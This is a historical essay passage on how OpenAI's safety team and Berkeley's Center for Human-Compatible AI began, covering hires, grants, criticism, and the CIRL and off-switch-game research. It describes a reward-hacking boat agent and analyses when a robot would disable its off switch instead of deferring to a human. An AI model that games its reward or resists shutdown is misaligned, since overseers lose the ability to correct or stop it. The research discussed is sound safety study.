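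According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, a secondary source, Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park around July 2015 to discuss starting an AI research organisation, and the guests included Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. All three later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and eventually worked at OpenAI, but none was on the staff at the start.

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company. The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". They named nine technical staff: Ilya Sutskever as research director, Brockman, and seven research engineers and scientists, including John Schulman. They described none of the nine as working on safety.

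In the announcement on OpenAI's website, the founders now say they believe AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reprinted the press release for the Future of Life Institute on the day it came out, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely". Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening three days earlier without that qualification. Somebody probably added "safely" at the last moment and somebody removed it later, unless the press release and the web page differed from the beginning. By March 2017, OpenAI mentioned safety first in its stated mission, which was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely.

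### Schulman, Amodei and Christiano

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, had only one author from OpenAI, Schulman. He had joined OpenAI as a machine learning researcher, and Amodei did not include him when describing the safety team a year later.

Christiano probably came to OpenAI as a student intern in 2016. Brockman welcomed him in a post titled *Team update* as a PhD student at Berkeley who had "written extensively" about AI safety, but did not call him an intern. Brockman probably wrote the post that spring or early that summer, because he also credited another recruit with much of the engineering on OpenAI Gym, a reinforcement learning toolkit released on 27 April 2016. In January 2017, Brockman and two colleagues listed Christiano among seven "former OpenAI interns" who had joined full-time, in a later post also titled *Team update*. Another of the seven was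 Prafulla Dhariwal, an undergraduate whom Brockman had welcomed alongside Christiano and who probably also came as a student intern in 2016. An internship would also fit Christiano's contract work at OpenAI on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

Amodei arrived between those two announcements. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview released on 21 July 2017, he told Robert Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had started "around" July of the previous year. In August 2016, OpenAI introduced him as a lead author of the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 and a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". When he left, OpenAI (2020) put his service at nearly five years, but Altman, in the same announcement, thanked him for four and a half, which agrees with a July 2016 start.

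He told Wiblin, "I mainly work on safety." That makes him the first person at OpenAI known to have had safety as a main job, but he said this a year after he arrived, and some of his early work was on other things. He had researched transfer learning, which means getting a system to use in one setting what it learned in another, and he called this only "a little bit safety motivated".

Ian Goodfellow could be counted as an earlier safety researcher at OpenAI, which announced on 31 March 2016 that he had joined from Google. He was known for his work on adversarial examples, which Amodei thought mattered for safety because an attacker could use them to sabotage a self-driving car. But OpenAI does not seem to have recruited him for safety work. In a February 2016 email to Musk, Brockman called him one of the top two scientists in the field whom OpenAI did not yet have, and then discussed his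 pay. Goodfellow had returned to Google by the spring of 2017.

Amodei also worked on Universe, a platform that let a learning agent play thousands of browser games from the pixels on the screen. He wanted to use it to test safety. Researchers could create a small distributional shift by training an agent on one racing game and moving it to another, then see how it misbehaved.

One game produced a good case of reward hacking. The player races a boat round a course and earns points by passing targets along the way, a rule built into the game that the researchers could not change. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets, which also gave it bursts of speed, and circled there instead of finishing the race. A year earlier, the standard illustration of reward hacking had been an imaginary cleaning robot. Universe's many copies of an agent ran out of step with one another, which standard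 learning methods handled badly, and by July 2017 OpenAI was moving to a replacement.

### Two people in a staff of 55

"We have a safety team that's so far, myself and Paul Christiano," Amodei told Wiblin, and a third person was to join in a few weeks. He put the whole staff at about 55. In January, when OpenAI reported a staff of 45, the safety team was the same two people, so the organisation grew during the first half of 2017 while its safety team stayed the same size.

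Later in the interview Amodei said that "three or four" people were doing technical safety work, which would be up to 7 per cent. He may have been counting the newcomer, or colleagues who helped but were not on the team. Tom Brown, for example, had joined OpenAI by January 2017 and co-wrote that summer's paper with DeepMind on training agents from human preferences, but Amodei did not name him as a member.

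Amodei did not name the third person either, but Geoffrey Irving is the most likely candidate. According to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, he had co-led a project at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems, and he went on to lead OpenAI's Reflection Team. He spent two years at OpenAI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). He was there in April 2019, so he must have started between the spring of 2017 and the spring of 2019, which makes August 2017 possible but not certain. In the interview, Amodei praised the theorem-proving work of "my friend, Geoffrey Irving" without hinting that Irving was about to join OpenAI, though he may have been keeping an unannounced move quiet.

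The team was small partly because many people at OpenAI doubted that there was any safety work to do yet. Amodei said most of them thought the dangers were worth considering, but many did not know whether concrete safety research was possible so early. When he and Christiano did such research, it persuaded some colleagues, but others said it was ordinary machine learning with no obvious connection to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). Amodei accepted that the doubters might turn out to be right.

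OpenAI also had difficulty recruiting. It would not lower its machine-learning standard for people who wanted to work on safety, and Amodei found many enthusiasts but few who met that standard. A lack of money does not seem to have been the problem, since OpenAI had received a large grant four months earlier from a funder that cared about safety.

The four founding dates for OpenAI's safety research are therefore as follows.

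| Kind of date | OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 21 June 2016 | Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| First hire | July 2016 | Amodei's recollection a year later; OpenAI announced him in August 2016 |
| Standing group | By January 2017 | Christiano, a former intern, had joined Amodei full-time |
| Public announcement | 21 July 2017 | Amodei described the team in Wiblin's podcast |

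Google Brain researchers led "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the first paper is only partly OpenAI's. If the first paper must have OpenAI's own safety staff among its main authors, it is the human-preferences paper of June 2017, a year later. The standing group could be dated earlier, to the summer of 2016, if Christiano was already spending most of his time on safety as an intern and his internship overlapped with Amodei's arrival. Outsiders knew about the work before July 2017. In April, the blogger Sarah Constantin called Christiano "the leading safety researcher at OpenAI", but she did not mention a team.

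### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year, to spend on anything. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

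OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and therefore from Karnofsky's influence. He intended to encourage work on alignment "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", along with high-quality basic research and careful study of future policy problems. The grant did not require OpenAI to hire any safety researchers.

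Open Philanthropy believed that a company or laboratory at the front of the field would probably develop very powerful AI. Such an organisation would decide whether safety researchers had a good place to work, and its example could make safety research respectable. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed the best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. OpenAI's leaders also shared many of Open Philanthropy's values, and OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were both in San Francisco.

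Open Philanthropy's staff expected the size of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to surprise people, because it was much larger than their other grants on AI risk. They argued that OpenAI would quite likely be extremely important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that a position close to events was more useful than backing any one line of research, because nobody could predict ten years ahead. They were also comfortable with the grant because OpenAI had other donors. Musk had given about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. OpenAI later said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else as a non-profit, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's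 grant, the grant made up as much as a third of it.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that when OpenAI launched, it had thought OpenAI was too confident that spreading AI widely would make the world safer, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be better. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view. Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership every year and ask whether it had changed anything OpenAI did.

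It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, the two members of OpenAI's safety team, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who would oversee their work and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties bear on Open Philanthropy's argument as well as on propriety, because it based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part on the views of our technical advisors" and did not explain whether Amodei and Christiano had been among those it asked.

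### Objections to OpenAI and to the grant

The sharpest public criticism came within weeks from Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research came close to superintelligence. If the research did come close, a second strong laboratory would push DeepMind into a race. DeepMind alone might have had time to check its work, but a team that fears losing is tempted to skip precautions, and a rival that notices has to hurry too. OpenAI's habit of publishing would also bring in more competitors, some of them careless. If the research did not come close, OpenAI would still draw attention, talent and money away from institutes that studied the long-term problem directly. Hoffman noted that the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such organisations combined,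 and that it also took up Karnofsky's time.

Christiano replied in the comments, speaking only for himself. He agreed that OpenAI was then "not investing much in alignment". On the race, he accepted that coordination gets harder as the number of groups grows, other things being equal, but thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect. He argued that someone who expected Google and DeepMind to act destructively would hardly leave the field to them just to keep the number of groups down, so the question was whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than the others. On openness, he thought the results of 2017 would have little effect on who could compete later, because the scarce resources would be computers and skilled researchers. He would have preferred OpenAI to explain its name differently.

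Other commenters disputed Hoffman's premise that the race had only two runners. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had strong research groups before OpenAI existed. One reader, Andrew Schreiber, thought AlphaGo had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because of Go's importance in East Asia. Another, Jeffrey Ladish, argued that AI researchers would be more willing to take safety advice from people who also made progress in machine learning than from the older institutes.

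The founders' emails, which Hoffman could not have seen, support part of his case. Altman had proposed the project so that someone other than Google would build AI first, which is a competitor's motive. The emails also show that the founders were more flexible about openness than their public image suggested. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed. The objection about publishing was therefore weaker than it looked in 2017, although OpenAI was partly to blame for the misunderstanding.

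Constantin worried instead that the safety team would define its subject too narrowly. MIRI wanted methods that would hold for an AI that rewrites itself and becomes far more capable than people. Christiano studied how to control systems built with the machine learning of the day, perhaps greatly scaled up. Constantin did not object to starting with Christiano's easier problem, but she feared that a rich and famous laboratory would teach a generation of researchers that it was the whole problem. She thought they would be glad to believe this because it would let them work on safety without leaving an ordinary career in machine learning.

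Christiano replied that she had misread the dispute. MIRI's researchers considered his approach impossible, he said, while he put the chance that it could work at about 50-50. He thought people should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying behind a very hard one. Amodei was more hopeful about the outcome in general. He told Wiblin there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI got closer, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the house never burns.

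Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant ever to an organisation that employed two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, and Constantin wrote that "from the outside, this looks like nepotism". She did not think personal ties were wrong in themselves. In her view, a manager may invite a friend to an interview, but the friend should then face the same test as everyone else, and Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of OpenAI with other groups working on safety. Disclosing the ties doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have made the same choice without them. Its best defence was that it was buying influence at a leading laboratory, so it had no need to rank safety charities. But Constantin also pointed out that such influence works in private, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the money had been well spent.

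### From two people to four subteams

Joshua Achiam, who started at OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and later became its chief futurist, described an early argument about safety when he testified at the Musk lawsuit trial in the spring of 2026. The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reported his account of a staff meeting in February 2018, which 50 to 60 people attended. Musk was leaving OpenAI and wanted to develop AGI at his car company, Tesla. Achiam interrupted to warn him that this could come at the expense of safety. Achiam recalled that Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. His colleagues then gave him a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Amodei was one of the two who presented it, according to *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court*, a report on the hearing.

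Achiam was recalling events from eight years earlier, and his story was useful to OpenAI's lawyers because Musk was presenting himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted. The trophy is still decent evidence that people outside the two-person team cared about safety by early 2018, but the trial record adds very little about who worked on it full time. The emails between May 2015 and September 2016 discuss salaries and star recruits in detail but never discuss hiring a safety researcher. Both sides chose which emails to release, so others may exist.

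The team grew quickly after its first year. By April 2019 safety was one of three divisions, beside capability and policy. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) lists four safety subteams. Clarity tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks. Foresight studied how networks change as they get bigger. Robustness studied whether a system with the right objective might still fail, for instance by causing a disaster during training. Reflection, Irving's own team, tried to teach systems what people want by asking people questions.

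One of Reflection's ideas was debate, in which two AI agents argue over a question and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful thing. A person might be able to judge the argument even if the question is too hard to answer unaided. Irving gave his audience an example of how this could fail. One agent, Alice, claims that there are no black swans, because otherwise her opponent Bob would have found one. If Bob is bad at searching, his failure to find one is weak evidence, but the judge may not know how good he is.

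Most of the people who built this division left within two years of Irving's talk. OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving and planned to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues, which became Anthropic. Altman called safety a company-wide priority and made it part of the job of Mira Murati, a senior vice president. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, commenters used Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles to list others who had left, including Olah, Brown, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, whose hiring was announced with Dario Amodei's. Irving had moved to DeepMind. Christiano left in 2021 and went on to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. By then, both members of the July 2017 safety team had left OpenAI.

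Jan Leike, who had worked with them on the human-preferences paper while at DeepMind, joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team. In July 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of a new group, Superalignment, formed to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, told the court in 2026 that her team was also disbanded in 2024. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she said that people often talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021, but that OpenAI became more like a product-focused company over time.

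Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer there. He was still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the United States government body that tests advanced AI models, and he agreed to withdraw from all the center's work on OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

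## How did Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI begin?

The University of California, Berkeley, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science. Open Philanthropy paid for the centre seven months before granting OpenAI $30 million. CHAI did most of its recruiting after its public announcement, whereas OpenAI's safety team had worked for months before anyone described it in public.

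### The launch, the people and the money

CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and its notice of the grant, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), are both dated 29 August on the centre's website. Khan's (2016) Los Angeles Times article, *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, differs only by a day, putting the unveiling on what must have been Tuesday 30 August.

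Russell had taught at Berkeley since the 1980s and was best known as co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than 1,300 universities use the textbook, according to CHAI's staff list, *Our People*. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, named seven other professors as co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan.

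Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later, so the grant, spread evenly, would not cover the first year. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, was giving him about $1.5 million over ten years. The Future of Life Institute had provided about $340,000, and DARPA, the United States military's research funder, about $280,000. Most of that money was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy considered those grants very competitive and did not wait for the result.

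Open Philanthropy wanted an academic centre mainly to build the field of AI safety. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move their careers into it, and to let people already in the field give it more of their time. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help to establish safety as a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that the successful ones had very often funded academic centres.

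The other reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation in the field. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

Open Philanthropy published no list of reservations about the grant, but it had let Berkeley staff review its account beforehand, which may have discouraged frank criticism. It came closest to expressing doubt in a forecast, which gave a 50 per cent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. Even odds on a fairly modest target suggest real uncertainty for a funder about to commit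 more than $5 million.

CHAI still had to recruit researchers when it launched. Russell told Conn that he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and start training them. CHAI lists Adam Gleave as a doctoral student from 2017 and Karthika Mohan as a postdoctoral researcher from the same year. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first workshop to 5 and 6 May 2017 and Rosie Campbell's arrival as assistant director to October 2017. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help with the launch, and in March 2018 he accepted a post as the centre's first research scientist.

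A standing group therefore probably dates from 2017. It may have formed earlier, since Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student, was already writing about value alignment with Russell in the first half of 2016. The date is harder to judge at a university than at a company, because professors teach and run several projects, and a student's "main job" is a degree.

### Russell's interest before AlphaGo

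The thinking behind the centre predates its launch. On 28 February 2014, nearly two years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Russell talked to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grew. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* (2014), they discussed the risks from superintelligent systems, what AI researchers thought of the subject, and which research should come next. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records that Jacob Steinhardt, later a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also took part. Russell was already on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

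That November, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), an essay for the website Edge, set out the aim that the centre later adopted. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted, Russell wrote that the field should change its goals and, "instead of pure intelligence", build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared a badly instructed machine to the genie in the lamp, which gives people what they ask for, not what they want. In a separate, undated piece for Edge, he suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one way to address this problem. He added that household robots and self-driving cars would need a good deal of the human value system, so the research would be useful long before anyone built a superintelligence.

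*AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, traces the central idea to a winter evening in 2014 on the Paris Metro. Russell was on sabbatical, listening to a choral piece on his way to a rehearsal, when it struck him that AI should serve moments like that one, which nobody could write down as an objective. The story is a neat recollection, but the dated essay supports its timing.

By the middle of 2015, Stuart Russell was presenting value alignment as a research problem. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture in Cambridge in which he covered value alignment and containment, meaning ways to keep an AI system from affecting the outside world. Russell also wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. His undated slides on the Future of Life Institute's website include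 a few lines on "Cooperative IRL", the subject of the centre's first research, but none of the theory, so they probably predate the paper on it.

Russell's interest in safety and his method came before the plan for a centre. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting his work with him several times, but it began to talk about a Berkeley centre "in more concrete terms" only after it had made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Those talks were in the same year as AlphaGo's announcement and its match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo therefore came too late to have inspired Russell's interest or method, though it could have affected how quickly the funding came. The DQN preprint is harder to rule out as an influence, since it appeared ten weeks before the conversation with GiveWell.

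### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an agent watches someone behave and infers which reward function would explain that behavior, rather than being given one. Russell had proposed the idea in 1998.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could avoid the problem of writing down what people want by having a robot watch a person, infer her reward function and then pursue it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in June 2016, two months before the center's launch, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell identified two flaws in this approach. First, if the person wants coffee in the morning, a robot that copies her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. They proposed giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, IRL assumes the person goes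 about her business efficiently, as if the robot were not there. Quickly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains the steps and shows where the spare beans are.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot play on the same side. A number or list of numbers, $\theta$, represents what the human cares about.

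1. Chance fixes the starting situation and $\theta$. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the situation and begins with a range of possible values for $\theta$, each with a probability.
2. In every round, the human and the robot each choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the situation $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and the human's preferences. The robot cannot observe this reward directly.
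4. The robot sees what the human did and revises its probabilities for $\theta$.

Teaching and learning arise without being written into the rules, because the human and the robot both score more if the robot understands her.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors illustrated this with an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each on its own. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and at the start the robot treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

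Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly better. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, because 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 is slightly more than the 1 point for making one of each. A robot that expects this concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, which makes staples look far better than paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each.

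| Human makes | Her points | Robot then makes | Its points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. So a designer should expect people who know that the robot is learning from them to do something other than simply demonstrate the best action.

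Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested this on a simulated map where some squares were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and then the robot had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. They compared "expert" demonstrations with "instructive" ones for 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. In one example, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that square was. The instructive demonstration also passed through another good area. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by misjudging the preferences.

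These tests involved no real people, and a formula chose the simulated human's lessons. The robot did best when it assumed that the human's moves were somewhere between random and perfect. If it assumed they were random, the lessons taught it nothing, and if it assumed they were perfect, many different preferences would explain the same path.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that a planner can treat the two players as one decision-maker who does not know the whole situation, which is a much easier problem than a general game of this type. But the proof assumes that someone can program both players with a strategy agreed beforehand, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality". The reduced problem was also still hard to solve. A 2018 paper from the same Berkeley group, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues' *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse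 Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human has all the information to cut the computation by an exponential factor. Its method also dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

People can switch off a machine that goes wrong, unless it prevents them. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent them, even without a survival instinct, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Earlier, researchers at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had tried to alter an agent's goals so that it would accept being shut down. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

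*The Off-Switch Game*, which the four Berkeley researchers put online on 24 November 2016, models the problem as a CIRL game. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human, $U$. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by telling her what it proposes and waiting for her to allow the action or press the switch.

In an example that follows the paper's rules but uses invented numbers, a robot is considering an action worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot trying to maximise her reward therefore does not disable the off switch.

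The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. If she presses the switch, the action must have been bad, and the robot does better by not taking it. Without that information, the robot has no motive to switch itself off, since it would give up the 60 per cent chance of a good result. A lightning strike that stopped the robot would not help either, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

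If the human makes the wrong choice 40 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad, she allows a good action with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as the robot gets by acting at once.

| Robot's choice | Average if the action is good | Average if the action is bad | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
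| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs 40% of the time | +6 | −4 | 2 |

If the human's error rate is $e$, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$. At 10 per cent it is worth 5. At 50 per cent it is worth only 1, so the robot would do better to disable the switch and act. The break-even point is 40 per cent, which is the chance that the robot is wrong in guessing that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer as long as the human errs less often than its own guess would. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is good should stop deferring once the human errs more than 5 per cent of the time, and one that is certain should defer only to a human who never errs.

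Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors gave an example where ignoring the switch seems right. When a self-driving car is taking a toddler to nursery school, nobody would want it to stop whenever the toddler pressed a big red button, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

They also worked out a more realistic version in which the human is more likely to get trivial choices wrong than important ones, and the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring is then

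$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises as the action gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to what is at stake. The second part is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. The robot should defer to her when the first part is larger than the second.

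They showed that a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty proposes worse actions, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They concluded that designers should match the robot's uncertainty to the information it actually lacks, because a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident but useless if it is too uncertain.

### Objections to the model

*The Off-Switch Game* used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which came out of a workshop in MIRI's network, objected that these assumptions were convenient but poorly justified and typically unrealistic. It worked out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. The paper thus repaired the model, which it still treated as describing something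 important about machines that can defer to a supervisor.

Human error is a more serious problem, because whether the switch works depends on the robot's estimate of it. In the example above, if the human errs only 10 per cent of the time but the robot estimates 50 per cent, the robot will act at once and average 2 points when it could have had 5. The rule that sensibly lets a car ignore a toddler would also let a machine ignore a competent adult it has misjudged. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledged that they had modelled only a very simple kind of mistake and left the effects of wrong assumptions for later work.

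Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have since extended the model to people with limited judgement in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They treated the human's response as a message about her preferences and tried several kinds of limited rationality, using real machine learning models. They again found that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, though uncertainty alone may not be enough. They also considered messages that reduce the payoff. In the numerical example, a robot that lost 3 points by asking a faultless human would still ask, since 6 − 3 is more than 2, but if it lost 5 it would act without asking. Finally, they covered cases where the human cannot say which of two outcomes is better, whereas the original game assumes that she always can.

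Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors pointed out a gap in their own model. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by giving her the chance to press the switch, but a real machine might have other sources. If it could disable the switch, find out the true value of the action some other way, and then decide, it would average 6 points, compared with 5 for deferring to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. As a direction for research, they suggested looking for robot strategies that work acceptably for a whole class of possible humans.

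The robot's incentive to defer also shrinks as it learns, and disappears once it is certain of what the human wants. This is harmless if the robot is right, because it will then do what the human wants anyway. But if it is confidently wrong, it has the least reason to let the human switch it off when the switch is most needed. The game only shows how a robot with well-founded uncertainty would behave, and building such a robot is a separate problem.

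### Was the centre a group of machine-learning practitioners?

CHAI's early papers look very different from DQN, and neither *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* nor *The Off-Switch Game* trains a deep network. The first uses small maps and a reward that is a weighted sum of each square's features. The second has theorems and graphs of the formulas, but no learning system. It mentions AlphaGo only in a joke that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go.

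The centre's purpose helps explain this. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a post on a Berkeley project's blog, quotes Russell as calling for "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions". Proofs are easier to find for a two-player game with three moves than for a network with millions of weights. Many of the professors also came from other parts of AI. Wellman studied markets and game theory, Griffiths modelled how people think, and Dragan worked on robots that move around and cooperate with people.

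Abbeel was the clearest exception. He had co-written an early algorithm for learning from demonstrations and had used that approach to teach helicopters aerobatics. He was also a leading practitioner of deep reinforcement learning, and his group at Berkeley pioneered its use in robots, including for walking and for guiding movements with cameras. He co-wrote the centre's first two important papers. He was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, while its safety team was forming, and *The Off-Switch Game* lists him at both Berkeley and OpenAI. Singh, at Michigan, had also made his main contributions in reinforcement learning.

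In 2016 the centre was therefore partly a group of machine-learning practitioners, but its safety research did not yet use the methods behind DQN and AlphaGo. Amodei and his co-authors had criticised earlier safety work for paying little attention to modern machine learning, and they might have said the same about these papers. One argument for studying a small game is that it shows exactly which assumption makes the robot defer, whereas an experiment with a large network shows only that it deferred on that occasion. Someone would still have to find out whether a trained network can have the kind of uncertainty the game requires.

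The centre's methods changed later. Open Philanthropy paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, to hire machine learning researchers to work with CHAI, and then gave it $1,126,160 for a computing cluster for the centre. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) described how CHAI researchers had beaten superhuman Go programs, which used deep learning as AlphaGo did, with "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". Russell took this as a sign that such systems do not understand Go in the ordinary sense, and it became one of his main arguments for provable safety.

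### The centre in 2025 and 2026

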